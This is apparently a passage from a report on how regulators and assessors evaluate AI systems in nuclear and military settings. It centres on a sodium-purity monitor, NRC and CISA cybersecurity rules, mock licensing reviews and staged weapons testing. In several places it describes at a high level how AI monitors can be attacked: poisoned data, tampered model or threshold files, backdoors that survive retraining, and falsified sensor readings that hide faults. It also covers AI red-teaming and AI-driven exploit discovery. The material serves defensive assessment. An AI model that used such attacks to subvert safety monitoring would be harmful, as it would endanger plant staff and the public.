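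The team can test the whole chain by introducing a harmless, known fault at the sensor end and confirming that the right component appears on the screen. It then repeats the test with one alteration at each interface and records whether anything blocked the alteration, whether anyone noticed it, and whether the diagnosis changed. The team should first repair any interface where all three results are bad.

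### Code that someone else wrote

The monitor also depends on software libraries, which usually load other libraries in turn. Smith and colleagues ask assessors to check all of these for known vulnerabilities, including the ones the monitor's developers may never have heard of. Public databases list reported flaws and the affected versions, so much of this work is automatic. When a library matches a reported flaw, the assessor still has to find out whether an attacker could reach the faulty function, since the monitor may never run it.

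The software that runs a model can have security flaws even if the model itself is perfect. In August 2025 the chip company NVIDIA patched several in Triton Inference Server, a program that runs trained models and returns their answers to other software. Researchers at the security company Wiz had found that an outsider without a password could take control of the server by combining errors in how it handled memory. The intruder could then steal the models, read the data passing through, or alter the answers. Accuracy tests would not have revealed these flaws, and owners could fix them by updating the server, without retraining any models.

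### Is AI testing just software testing?

In *AI Red Teaming* (2024), Spring and Bawa, two officials at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), argue that AI red-teaming belongs inside the established practice of software testing, evaluation, verification and validation. They respond to three reasons people give for treating AI as a separate case.

One is that AI can injure people. They reply that other software can too, and give the example of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s whose software flaws led to several deaths. The cause was a race condition, in which a program carries out operations in the wrong order. Such errors come and go unpredictably and can be hard to trace to particular lines of code.

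Software without AI also has to cope with situations its developers didn't foresee. Spring and Bawa give the example of automatic braking in cars, which has to work on slick roads and with unexpected pedestrians whether or not it contains AI. Its designers already have to consider how likely such events are and how much safety margin to leave.

The third is that AI is unpredictable, and that a small change in its input can produce a completely different output. Spring and Bawa reply that all software is "fundamentally probabilistic". They cite Rice's theorem, which implies that no method can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property. They also cite a 2021 flaw in NGINX, a popular web server, in which changing one or a few bytes of network input could give an attacker total control of the machine.

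They accept that AI needs different tools and some adaptation, but consider the differences "none so large as to warrant a drastically different approach". An organisation that sets up a parallel process for AI would waste time and money and probably relearn old lessons.

The first two replies are convincing. The sodium monitor supports them, since most of the weaknesses in the table above would exist even if it contained no AI. The third reply is weaker. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but engineers can still prove properties of a particular program, especially a small one written with proof in mind. Undecidable does not mean probabilistic either, because most programs give the same answer to the same input. The NGINX example also leaves out that programmers corrected the faulty code, after which anyone could check that the old attack no longer worked, whereas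 a neural network may have no faulty code to correct.

Spring and Bawa also define AI red-teaming broadly, as third-party evaluation of safety and security. By that definition, an outside team could say it had red-teamed a pump monitor after only measuring its miss rate, without attacking it. An applicant who submits a "red-team report" should therefore say what the team did.

### What carries over from software security, and what doesn't

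Much of conventional cybersecurity assessment applies almost unchanged. Assessors can use vulnerability databases to check the monitor's libraries, operating system and database, as they would for a payroll system. Penetration tests show whether an intruder could get from an office computer to the threshold file. CISA already offers such tests, and Spring and Bawa report that its partners have begun to request them for large language models.

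Rules of engagement also carry over, but they must be stricter at an industrial site, where even a routine network scan can crash an old controller. For the sodium loop, the owner might let the team read files on the live system but require it to make all changes on a copy.

A component inventory, or software bill of materials, lists everything inside a product so that an owner can quickly check whether a newly reported flaw affects it. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) advises owners to request one from their suppliers, and notes that the minimum contents are the same for AI as for other software. That minimum isn't really enough for the sodium monitor, because its diagnoses can change after a recalibration even if every program keeps the same version number. The inventory should also identify the fitted model, the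 records used to calibrate it and the settings in force.

Vulnerability databases are much less useful for the model itself. They work because thousands of organisations run the same version of the same program, and one of them can warn the rest. If a plant fits a model to its own data, nobody else runs that model, so no other organisation can warn the plant about its flaws. CISA suggests that AI vendors should tell customers when they discover signs that a product can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, which would be a partial substitute. An assessor can check whether the contract requires this.

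Software flaws and model weaknesses differ most in how they are repaired. When a library has a flaw, its maintainers usually publish a corrected version, and the owner installs it, confirms that the attack fails and checks that everything else still works. A weakness in a learned model often has no patch, so the developers may have to collect new data and retrain the model. Retraining invalidates the earlier performance results and may not remove a backdoor.

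If an intruder can shift the readings of two thermocouples together so that the equations in the sodium monitor's physics model still balance, recalibration will not expose the change. The owner needs to add another equation or another sensor, which is a design change and could take much longer than a software update.

In the meantime, the owner can often reduce the danger without repairing the model, for example by locking down the data store or having a technician confirm each diagnosis by hand. The assessor's report should distinguish between weaknesses the owner has removed and those the owner has only made harder to exploit, even though a software team would probably mark both as closed.

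### The US rules for reactors

METL has no reactor, but a power plant that installed a similar monitor would have to consider the NRC's cybersecurity rules. The main one, *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks* in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires "high assurance" that a plant has adequately protected its digital systems against cyberattacks, up to a level of threat that the NRC defines. The plant must protect the integrity of data as well as software, use several layers of defence, and evaluate changes to protected systems before making them. The NRC approves the plant's overall security plan, and the plant keeps the detailed procedures and analyses on site for inspectors to examine.

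The rule covers systems associated with safety, security and emergency preparedness, as well as supporting equipment if an attack on it would adversely affect one of those functions. Whether this includes the sodium monitor is debatable. A plant could argue that the monitor only advises maintenance staff and that other instruments protect the reactor. That is reasonable while staff also inspect the cold trap on a fixed schedule. If the plant drops those inspections because the monitor works so well, a false "no fault" could go unchallenged, and the case for protecting the monitor becomes much stronger. The assessor should ask what the plant has stopped doing since it got the monitor.

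The rule doesn't mention machine learning, so it doesn't specify whether a recalibration counts as a change that the plant must evaluate first. An assessor would do well to assume that it does, because a recalibration can alter the monitor's diagnoses as much as a new version of the software can.

Plants licensed under Part 53, a framework for advanced reactors that the NRC completed in March 2026, can choose a different rule, *Technology-inclusive requirements for protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, also in the Code of Federal Regulations. It sets a standard of "reasonable assurance" and bases the strength of a plant's security programme on the harm that an attack could cause. The cold-trap monitor could therefore need less protection at a plant where impure sodium is less dangerous, provided that someone has properly analysed the consequences.

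Sandia helped the NRC draft guidance for this approach, which has three tiers of analysis. Analysts first look at the whole plant and identify consequences that the reactor's physics rules out. They then examine how an attacker could reach the functions that still matter, and finally choose protections for individual systems. For the sodium monitor, analysts would start by assuming that every diagnosis is false and working out how far the plant's condition could deteriorate before something else stopped it. Sandia also offers ARCADE, a public set of tools that connects emulated controllers and networks to physics simulators. Assessors could use it to test how a controller responds to a false temperature reading without endangering a real sodium system.

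The rules may soon change. NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), proposed in June, would let new applicants under the older licensing frameworks choose between the two cybersecurity rules. The NRC would also revise its guide to the main rule, cutting about 19% of the security controls to focus on safety and security over "general cybersecurity hygiene". Comments closed on 27 July. The proposal was apparently still pending in late October, when gHale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the same executive order.

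Whether the cuts matter for an AI monitor depends on which controls they remove. "Hygiene" may include practices such as removing unused accounts, which have little direct connection to reactor safety but can keep an intruder from reaching a configuration file.

The proposal would also abolish a separate system for reporting cyber events, because no plant has ever used it. The NRC explains that plants have reported incidents through the general safety and security channels instead, so an assessor can't use the dedicated system to estimate how often attackers reach equipment like the monitor. NRC staff are still researching AI's benefits and risks in this area, according to an NRC presentation on cybersecurity inspections.

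### Guidance for industrial control systems

CISA's 2025 principles, which nine agencies from seven countries wrote, cover AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. They are voluntary but more specific about AI than the reactor rules are.

A plant installing the sodium monitor should preferably send data out to it rather than give it a permanent connection into the control network. An intruder who took over the monitor would then have no direct route to the heaters. The one-way link could still carry false data to the monitor, however, and the plant would lose this protection if someone later added a return connection so that the monitor could adjust a set point automatically.

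CISA also advises owners to log the AI's inputs and outputs, keep a known good state that they can restore, and set limits beyond which the plant goes back to conventional methods. An assessor can test all of this, for example by altering a threshold on a test copy, measuring how long staff take to notice, and then timing the return to the last approved version. Someone has to know which version that was for the backup to be useful.

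The principles recommend testing first on separate infrastructure, then on more realistic equipment, including real hardware, and only then in production. They state that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. The language model in PRO-AID explains a diagnosis that a physics calculation has already made, so it seems to comply. Its compliance would be harder to defend if operators came to rely on the explanation alone, or if a later version used the language model to choose between two possible faults.

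A plant that follows all this advice still has no certificate to cite. CISA acknowledges that current international standards for AI are mostly designed for office-type computing, and that AI may not meet the strict safety standards of industrial plants. For now, the assessor has to base the argument on what the monitor is connected to and what consequences it could have.

### How long a clean result lasts

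If the team finds no serious weakness in the monitor's software, that result applies only to the versions tested, as of the date of the test. It can become outdated even if the plant changes nothing, because someone may later discover a flaw that was already there.

A simple model gives an idea of the time scale. If people discover relevant serious flaws at an average rate of λ a year, independently of one another, the probability that none has appeared after t years is

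P(still clean) = e^(−λt)

As an invented example, suppose the monitor uses 40 outside components, and people find a serious, reachable flaw in each about once every 20 years. Then λ = 2 per year, and the result has an even chance of remaining valid for about four months. If AI tools triple the rate of discovery, that period falls to about six weeks.

By 2026, AI systems could find flaws in software and write programs to exploit them. They reduce the human effort this takes, which matters particularly for specialised software like the monitor's. Few human experts would spend weeks studying a program that runs at one or two sites, but an attacker with a copy can now have an AI system do it. It is also less reassuring than it once was if the assessor finds nothing in three weeks of expert work, because more attackers can now carry out a search of that size.

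AI also shortens the time owners have to install a patch before attackers can exploit the flaw it fixes. Attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old version of the software with the new one. Suppose they used to need 60 days to turn that into a working attack, while a plant needs 90 days to test and install the patch. The plant was exposed for 30 days. If an AI system writes the attack in one day, the plant is exposed for 89 days. Reactor operators can't install patches immediately because they have to evaluate changes to protected systems first.

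Defenders can use the same tools. Developers can find flaws before releasing a program, and an assessor can repeat a search whenever a better AI system appears. This might eventually leave fewer flaws to find. But a plant benefits only when it installs the corrected software, and some industrial equipment runs for decades on programs that nobody maintains any more.

The NRC is moving its cybersecurity inspections from every two years to every three, according to ANS's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). In the example above, even without AI, this lowers the chance that a result would still be valid at the next inspection from about 1.8% to 0.25%. The result would almost certainly have expired either way, so the longer interval matters little compared with what the plant does between inspections.

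An assessor can plan for this by recording the date of each result, the versions tested, and the tools used, including any AI system. The report can also specify what should trigger a new search: a newly published flaw in a listed component, a new network connection, or a substantially better AI tool for finding flaws. If the component list is kept in a standard format, the plant can check it for new flaws every day with almost no effort.

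Protections that don't depend on flawless software should last longer. An AI system that finds a flaw in the monitor still can't send commands back through a link that physically carries data only one way. If a technician checks the cold trap with a separate instrument every month, an intruder with complete control of the monitor can hide a clogged trap for a month at most. That limit holds only if the technician does the check even when the screen shows "no fault".

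## Mock reviews by nuclear regulators

In 2025 and 2026, nuclear regulators in several countries practised reviewing AI systems on invented applications. In the most detailed exercise to become public, Argonne wrote a mock application for its sodium monitor, Sandia evaluated it, and the NRC took part as regulator. British regulators worked through cases on weld inspection and radioactive waste, and an international group did the same for plant monitoring. None of these exercises led to a licence or permission to use an AI system, but they show assessors what experienced reviewers ask about such systems and which questions they put off.

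### From gaps in the readings to a list of faults

PRO-AID uses the plant's piping and instrumentation diagram, a drawing that shows which instruments are on which pipes, to rank the faults that could explain a gap between its physics model and the readings.

An invented example with three checks shows how the ranking works. Check A is the economizer's energy balance. Check B is the expected heat loss along the pipe to the cold trap. Check C compares the flow through the trap with the flow the pump should produce. Checks A and B use readings from thermocouple 117, and all three use readings from the flow meter. The table gives the probability that each fault would push each check outside its uncertainty band.

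| Fault | Check A | Check B | Check C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased thermocouple 117 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Faulty flow meter | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Clogged cold trap | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Suppose that A and B are outside their bands and C is inside. If the checks are independent for any given fault, the probabilities of this pattern are:

- Thermocouple: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.770
- Flow meter: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128
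- Clogged trap: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

If the three faults were equally likely beforehand, the monitor divides each number by the total and gives 86% for the thermocouple, 14% for the flow meter and 0.1% for the trap. But if flow meters at this plant fail four times as often as thermocouples, the same readings give 60% for the thermocouple and 40% for the flow meter. The independence assumption also needs checking, because A and B share a thermocouple. A burst of noise in that instrument can upset both, and the monitor would then count the same evidence twice.

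An engineer can follow every step of this calculation, which makes PRO-AID a fairly easy case for a first review. Enlit World reports that operators can use PRO-AID's language model to ask questions about the system and its measurements, but the exercise published in the slides by Vilim and colleagues covers only the physics-based diagnosis.

### Is the application ready to review?

In the first of the review's two steps, the evaluators checked whether the safety analysis report, the applicant's written case, contained enough information to review. They used the Trust Calibration Maturity Model, which Steinmetz and colleagues designed to help users decide how far to trust an AI system for a particular task. The model rates five dimensions on four levels: not addressed, basic, systematic and comprehensive. A system reaches a level only if it meets every criterion for that level.

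Steinmetz and colleagues scored two systems as examples. One was ChatGPT, running GPT-4, as an aid for answering questions about nuclear science. The other was PhaseNet, a neural network that identifies when earthquake waves arrive in seismic recordings.

| Dimension | Some of what level 3 requires | ChatGPT | PhaseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Systematic tests on the actual task, with at least one estimate of uncertainty | 2 | 3 |
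| Bias and robustness | Measurements of several kinds of each, and a statement of when to use the system | 2 | 1 |
| Transparency | Users have an approximate but faithful idea of how the system works | 1 | 2 |
| Safety and security | Defences from trusted parties, red-team tests and known sources of training data | 2 | 1 |
| Usability | Usability tests, thorough documentation and user feedback | 3 | 1 |

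PhaseNet scores only 1 for bias and robustness because nobody had measured its robustness, although its developers had identified sources of bias and measured some of it. ChatGPT scores 2 for performance because its public test results covered general science questions, not nuclear science.

The performance score measures how well a system's performance has been characterised, not how well the system performs. A monitor that misses 40% of faults could reach level 4 if its developers had measured the miss rate thoroughly. This is sensible for a readiness check, since reviewers need results to assess, even bad ones, but it would be a poor basis for approval. Vilim and colleagues call their version of the checklist "Qualitative Acceptance Criteria", which could easily lead an applicant to think that a high score means the system is acceptable.

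Their version also shortens the criteria. Level 3 in safety and security requires "quantified vulnerability" and "broad guardrails", with no mention of red-team tests, so an applicant could perhaps claim that level from a calculation, without anyone having tried to attack the system. The full criteria would be safer, though some of them suit a chatbot better than a plant monitor. For example, one criterion is whether outside companies can see a user's questions, which matters much more for an analyst using ChatGPT than for a program that reads thermocouples.

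Steinmetz and colleagues want an expert familiar with the system to do the scoring, and acknowledge that the criteria are somewhat subjective. In a licensing review, the people most familiar with the system usually work for the applicant. The regulator would therefore need to see the evidence behind each score and decide beforehand what level each dimension must reach. The mock review's slides don't give a minimum level. Level 4 is an aspiration for most systems, and a lower level is often enough.

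### From three assessments to five headings

In the second step, Sandia evaluated the monitor's safety under headings that follow the same five dimensions. The table compares these headings with the three assessments that Smith and colleagues proposed in 2023. The last column is an interpretation, since the connection isn't explicit in the slides.

| Heading in 2025 | What the evaluators wanted to know | Closest assessment in 2023 |
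|---|---|---|
| Performance | How well the model does its task, including the quality of its data and its uncertainty | Performance |
| Bias and robustness | Whether it will cause surprises in use, for example when an assumption fails | Mostly performance |
| Transparency | Whether the model is correct | Performance |
| Safety and security risks | Whether someone can subvert the model or the infrastructure around it | Model vulnerability and cybersecurity |
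| Usability | Whether people may misread the output or trust it too much | None specifically |

The performance assessment is now split across three headings, while the model-vulnerability and cybersecurity assessments, which both deal with attackers, share one. The slides don't show how the evaluators divided their time. If a regulator gave each of the five headings equal effort, attacks would get a fifth of it, compared with two thirds if effort were split equally among the three 2023 assessments.

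The single security heading also makes it easier to overlook half of the work. A team could scan the network, check the configuration files and report on "safety and security" without trying to fool the model. Steinmetz and colleagues include resistance to adversarial manipulation in their definition of robustness, so a test with deliberately altered readings could go under either heading, and each specialist might reasonably assume that the other was doing it.

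An advantage of the new arrangement is its attention to usability, which the 2023 method covers only in passing. This matters because an accurate diagnosis does little good if the technician misreads it. A regulator could keep the five headings and still require two separate results under security, one for attacks on the model and one for attacks on the surrounding software and data.

### What the evaluators asked

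Vilim and colleagues list 12 typical questions from Sandia's requests for additional information. Three concern how the developers built and tested the monitor, two concern its behaviour, and seven concern deployment and operation. None of the 12 concerns an attack, although the evaluators named data poisoning, model tampering and insecure configuration files as risks under the security heading. The list gives only themes, and the evaluators may have kept security questions out of a public talk.

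One of the two questions about behaviour is what happens when the operators remove a faulty sensor. In the example above, if only check C is outside its band, the monitor gives a clogged trap a probability of about 96%, because a faulty flow meter would probably have pushed A and B outside their bands too. If the plant has already taken thermocouple 117 out of service, A and B no longer provide independent checks, and a symptom in C gives about 53% for the trap and 47% for the flow meter. The monitor still raises the alarm, but it can barely distinguish between the two faults. An applicant who tests the monitor only with all sensors working won't discover this.

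The other covers how accuracy varies with each input. A monitor may perform well at normal flow but badly when the pump runs slowly, and a single accuracy figure would not show the difference.

Several questions about deployment concern numbers that the developers have to choose, including the detection threshold. Suppose they set each band at three standard deviations and the noise follows a normal distribution. A healthy check will fall outside its band about 0.27% of the time. If the real noise is 1.5 times as large as they estimated, the band covers only two standard deviations, and a healthy check will fall outside it about 4.6% of the time, producing 17 times as many false symptoms. This is why the evaluators wanted to know how anyone would check the uncertainty estimates in service.

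The reviewers also asked about the logic for declaring a sensor faulty and how the monitor fits into existing maintenance procedures. If two instruments have 60% and 40% probabilities of being the faulty one, a procedure that tells the technician to replace the top-ranked instrument would be wrong four times in ten. Checking both by hand before replacing either would avoid most of these mistakes without changing the software.

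The hardest question is what performance the monitor needs before a plant can use it. The exercise left this open, but a simple calculation shows how a plant might derive the figure from the effect on safety. Suppose that a cold trap clogs once every five years, that a monthly manual inspection catches 95% of the clogs the monitor misses, and that the plant can accept one undetected clog per 1,000 years. If m is the monitor's miss rate, then

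0.2 × m × 0.05 ≤ 0.001, so m ≤ 0.10

How reliable the monitor must be depends heavily on what else the plant does. With the manual inspection, the monitor is allowed to miss up to one clog in ten, which an applicant can demonstrate with 95% confidence by running 29 independent trials without a miss. Without the inspection, the limit falls to one in 200, and the applicant needs 598 such trials.

### What followed the exercise

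The participants concluded that the readiness checklist could make reviews more efficient, that applicants prepare better when they know the criteria in advance, and that safety analysis should examine deployment while the system is still in development. Most of the published questions were about deployment, which is consistent with the last conclusion. The case for the checklist is weaker because nobody ran a comparison review without one.

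*AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) set out a plan for the NRC to publish the exercise as a Research Information Letter, one of its formats for research findings. On 12 March 2026, Vilim, Munson and Dennis presented a draft report, according to the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*. No final version seems to be public as of early December 2026. Without it, outsiders can't see how Argonne answered the questions, how the monitor scored, or whether Sandia would have recommended approval.

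Argonne has since used the sodium monitor to test the idea of having AI agents handle routine exchanges between applicant and regulator, which Dave (2026) proposes in *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*. His team studied more than 1,200 documents from advanced reactor applications and found that 95% of the interactions involved no issue that blocked progress. In a simulated exchange from *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (2026), an applicant's agent discloses that its formal test reports are incomplete. The regulator's agent then drafts a formal request for software specifications, error measurements for each virtual sensor and an uncertainty analysis. An NRC reviewer has to approve the request before it goes out.

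AI wrote these questions, so they are not evidence of what Sandia or the NRC asked. Dave estimates that the system would shorten reviews by 65% and cut labour by up to 77%. The same slides compare $500 million over seven years with $28 million over 15 months. Those figures imply reductions of 94% in cost and 82% in time, so the estimates presumably use different baselines. Agents that learn from past NRC documents may also ask few questions about attacks on AI models, because few earlier applications gave reviewers a reason to raise them.

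### Welds and waste in Britain

British regulators use a "sandbox" to work through proposals for new technology with companies before anyone applies for permission. A 2023 pilot examined AI for targeting plant maintenance and for operating robots in confined spaces, according to World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector*. *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), describes the results of a second project, which ran for seven months and ended in March 2026. This project used more detailed proposals than the pilot, from four organisations: Sellafield, Nuclear Restoration Services, Rolls-Royce Submarines, and the company building Hinkley Point C.

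The participants wrote parts of mock assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is good enough for its purpose. The three main claims in each case were that the requirements are defined well enough, that the system meets them at the start, and that it will continue to meet them. This structure has some advantages over Sandia's five headings. The applicant has to state the requirements first, and later changes in the data or the plant get as much prominence as the original test.

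In the first case, one AI component looks for defects in radiographs of welds and a second decides which defects require action. The target is the current industry standard, a 90% probability of detecting actionable defects with 95% confidence. An applicant could meet it with 29 detections in 29 independent trials. The target has to apply to both components together, because if each is independently right 90% of the time, together they catch only 81% of actionable defects.

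How much a missed defect matters depends on which films the radiographer checks. In one description of the plan, the radiographer reviews every film the AI flags as having an actionable defect and only occasionally looks at those it has cleared. If 20 films in 1,000 show actionable defects, the AI finds 18, and the radiographer re-examines a random 5% of the cleared films, there is about a 90% chance that the radiographer will see neither of the two missed films. In another description in the same report, the radiographer checks only a sample drawn from all of the AI's decisions, which would be an even weaker safeguard.

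The developers had also trained and tested the models only on images of weld defects, so the tests couldn't show how often the system would reject a good weld. ONR notes that false alarms cause extra work and missed defects create a safety risk, so an assessor would need results for both.

The second case covers two jobs in waste management. In one, a camera films falling drops of radioactive sludge, and software estimates from their shape how runny the sludge is, to help an operator decide how far to fill a container. The preliminary aim is to characterise at least two of every three drops correctly. If the software gets each drop right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, it will meet this aim in about 90% of sets of three. But drops from the same batch under the same lighting will probably produce similar errors, so the figure could be lower. The developers had not yet assembled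 the training data.

In the other job, AI picks out certain items from mixed waste so that more radioactive items don't end up with less radioactive ones. The existing manual process makes no such errors, and the aim is to work faster without introducing any. The AI detects about 80% of the items it should pick out. A gamma detector, which contains no AI, checks the items the AI has identified. If it checks only those, it can catch harmless items picked out by mistake but not radioactive items the AI missed. An assessor should find out what happens to the roughly 20% that the AI misses.

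ONR found no fundamental reason why these proposals would be incompatible with existing regulation, but noted that it had limited information. The report "does not represent a formal regulatory position", and an independent team would assess any real application. The project was not a neutral test of whether plants should use these systems, because its stated purpose was to speed up the safe use of AI and a government fund paid for it.

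Some practical findings would help in any review. ONR expects operators to understand a supplier's AI well enough to judge it, because they remain legally responsible if it fails. Contracts must therefore give operators access to evidence that the supplier may regard as its intellectual property. Operators also need a way to decide which changes require a full retest, and a plan for keeping up the skills of staff who no longer do the work by hand.

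### The international case

The Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body within the OECD, runs a similar project called RegLab. Participants come from regulators and technical organisations in countries including Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, Spain, the UK and the US. In the first cycle, in late 2025, they considered a hypothetical AI system that monitors data from many sensors for signs of abnormal behaviour. *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (Nuclear News, 2026) describes how the group built a mock case covering safety, security, safeguards against the misuse of nuclear material, and environmental protection, and examined it over two workshops.

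OECD NEA's *AI in nuclear operations* lists four aims for the system: detecting faults early, managing changing risks, planning maintenance and justifying operating the plant closer to its limits. The last aim deserves much more scrutiny than the others, because a plant that relies on the system to justify a smaller safety margin has less room for error when the system is wrong.

Participants concluded that explainable AI is essential but insufficient where the safety stakes are high, according to OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*. Plants still need defence in depth, or several independent layers of protection. The sodium monitor, for example, would explain its diagnosis just as clearly if an intruder had altered the readings.

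RegLab also recommends using representative, well-managed data and setting up working groups on standards for testing AI. It is less useful than the American and British exercises for seeing how a review would go, because participants discussed a type of system and had no specific product or test results to question.

### Are the existing rules enough?

In June 2023, the NRC began reviewing its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to comply. According to the NRC, the resulting October 2024 report found the framework generally sufficient for AI. But Dennis counts 71 guides with potential gaps, in eight categories. Some are written for a person carrying out an action that AI might take over. Others cover testing before a plant starts up, periodic monitoring, or software for critical uses, without accounting for how AI differs.

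The contractor, Southwest Research Institute, recommended new guidance on data quality, testing for rare events, fail-safe design, and the testing of computations and predictions. It also suggested a pilot programme and a look at other federal agencies' work. An NRC working group then compared nine ways to proceed. It preferred new guidance, ranging from a desk guide for staff to a general regulatory guide on AI. It was less keen on writing new regulations, revising old guides one at a time, making no changes, or relying on industry standards for AI. The review had found that those standards don't readily fill the gaps.

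ONR argues that British regulation can accommodate AI more easily than a rules-based system can, because it sets goals, mainly to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable, and leaves the method to the operator. The American review weakens this argument somewhat, since a regulator with far more detailed requirements reached a similar conclusion about its own framework. Flexibility also leaves the applicant to decide how accurate a monitor has to be. Participants in the weld case could use an existing industry standard, but those in the American exercise had no equivalent for the sodium monitor.

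The two regulators and their Canadian counterpart published joint principles in September 2024. The principles cover the use of existing engineering practice, human factors, system design, management over the system's lifetime, and documentation of the safety argument. According to MeriTalk, the regulators think nobody can yet quantify how likely an AI component is to fail.

Taken literally, this claim is too strong. The weld inspectors' target is a failure probability, and they can test against it if their sample of welds is representative. But testing becomes much harder when the required probability is very low or conditions keep changing. Showing that a component fails less than once in 10,000 demands takes about 30,000 independent trials without a failure, and the result applies only to demands like those in the test.

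This may also explain an apparent contradiction in ONR's position. A research report it commissioned, published in April 2026, found no suitable way yet to assure AI whose failure would have serious consequences. The sandbox report from the same month is more optimistic, but in some of its cases AI played only a minor role and other steps in the work partly made up for its mistakes. The regulators have therefore made the most progress on uses that require the least reliance on AI. ONR does see signs that careful system design could allow an adequate safety argument for some further applications.

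### How much scrutiny should a monitor get?

The joint principles include a chart that plots AI uses by autonomy and by the safety significance of a failure. ONR chose its sandbox cases partly to move from uses that are low on both measures towards the middle of the chart. In February 2026, the NRC published a more detailed method for condition monitoring, the Risk-Informed Graded Approach, which helps reviewers decide how closely to examine an application. Iyengar lists four factors.

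The first factor is the importance of the equipment, which is rated using four existing categories. RISC-1 equipment has formal safety-related status and contributes significantly to safety. RISC-2 lacks the formal status but contributes significantly. RISC-3 has the status but contributes little to safety, and RISC-4 has no such status and also contributes little. The second factor is whether the monitor describes the equipment's condition, diagnoses a fault or predicts a future one. Reviewers then consider what a failure could lead to, such as a malfunction or a wrong action by staff, and whether the technology is proven or new.

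The sodium monitor diagnoses faults in a purification system that Vilim and colleagues describe as safety-significant, which would correspond to RISC-1 or RISC-2. A wrong answer can send a technician to the wrong part, and the technology is fairly new. The monitor should therefore get close attention. The same software on a RISC-4 ventilation fan would need much less, even with an identical error rate.

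The approach is NRC research, not a binding rule. It covers only condition monitoring, so a reviewer couldn't use it to decide how to treat an AI system that controls a reactor. None of the four factors directly measures exposure to attack, so a monitor on an isolated computer could receive the same rating as one permanently connected to a supplier's network. An assessor who uses the approach to divide up the work should consider network access separately.

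The other exercises have also put off examining attacks on AI systems. ONR calls these systems "uniquely susceptible to adversarial attacks" and wants operators to trace the origin of all outside data, models and software. But the four topics for detailed discussion in both of its cases were the requirements, the evidence of meeting them, later monitoring, and cooperation between people and AI. RegLab plans to cover AI and cybersecurity in a later cycle, in 2026 or 2027, according to OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project* (2025).

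Real applications may come sooner than that. At an NRC meeting in May 2026, Steven Unikewicz of the reactor company TerraPower described plans for the Natrium plant in Wyoming, which the company hopes to have online in 2030. The NRC reports that TerraPower wants to use continuous monitoring to meet code requirements for equipment including the plant's valves, and eventually to monitor nine units from one central location. An intruder at that location might be able to hide faults at all nine. Juan Peralta of the NRC said at the end of the meeting that the agency may look at cybersecurity when it considers condition monitoring.

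## Military test and evaluation of AI

In the nuclear mock reviews, regulators mostly examined written cases. The US armed forces also test equipment themselves, in stages, before troops rely on it. Civilian assessors can borrow much of this practice, but staged testing relies on the product staying the same afterwards, and AI systems often change.

### What each stage is meant to catch

*Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists developmental, operational and live-fire tests. Contractors and the government both carry out developmental tests, but only the government carries out operational and live-fire tests. Live-fire tests show how well a system configured for combat survives an attack and how much damage it can do. Cyber testing is organized separately. The table gives invented faults for an uncrewed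 boat that detects ships by camera.

| Test | What it asks | A fault it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Developmental | Does the system meet its technical specifications? | The detector misses small vessels beyond 300 metres |
| Operational | Can ordinary crews carry out the mission with it? | Crews switch the detector off because it stops the boat for seagulls |
| Live-fire | Does it survive a hit, and does its weapon work? | One hit on the mast disables both the camera and the radar |
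| Cyber | Can an intruder disrupt the mission? | Someone with a maintenance laptop can replace the model file |

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes how the Air Force connects the stages of testing. The office that runs a programme writes a test and evaluation master plan, which contains evaluation criteria, decision points, thresholds (the minimum acceptable results) and objectives (the desired results). A system that fails developmental testing goes back to the engineers, and one that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing. Testing in this order saves money because faults found on a test bench don't take up time in sea trials. Fixing thresholds in advance also makes it harder to lower the pass mark after a bad result.

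*War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, has issued a separate manual for developmental cyber tests. Red teams also attack systems during operational tests and military exercises. But according to the National Academies, the Pentagon's independent test office managed no red teams specifically for AI in 2023, though it intended to study adversarial attacks on models. Of Sandia's three assessments, the military had two stages for testing performance and a separate track for cybersecurity, but no settled place for testing model vulnerability.

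### The Air Force in 2023

The National Academies committee found that the Air Force had not yet developed a standard, repeatable process for testing and sustaining AI. One speaker told the committee, "We are not classically trained to do this." As of April 2021, the Air Force and Space Force had 80 projects involving AI, 74 of which were research and development. Test leaders told the committee that, except perhaps in secret programmes, the Air Force had not bought any modern AI through its standard process for major programmes. AI came in through demonstrations, prototypes and upgrades to equipment already in service, so it could bypass the point at which staged tests normally happen.

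The committee also found no clear distinction between developmental and operational testing for AI. An aircraft can finish one stage and move to the next, but the developers of a learned model need data from real operations to improve it. They then retrain the model, and the new version needs developmental testing again. For this, an aircraft has to record its sensor data in a usable form and send it back. Commercial tools for this usually assume a fast, constant connection. A unit near the fighting may not have one, so the unit might have to retrain and test models on site.

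On Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse imagery, one company's tools tested models on data their developers had not seen and cut evaluation time from months to hours. But such tools measured the accuracy of the model alone, mostly for computer vision, and not how the whole system behaved.

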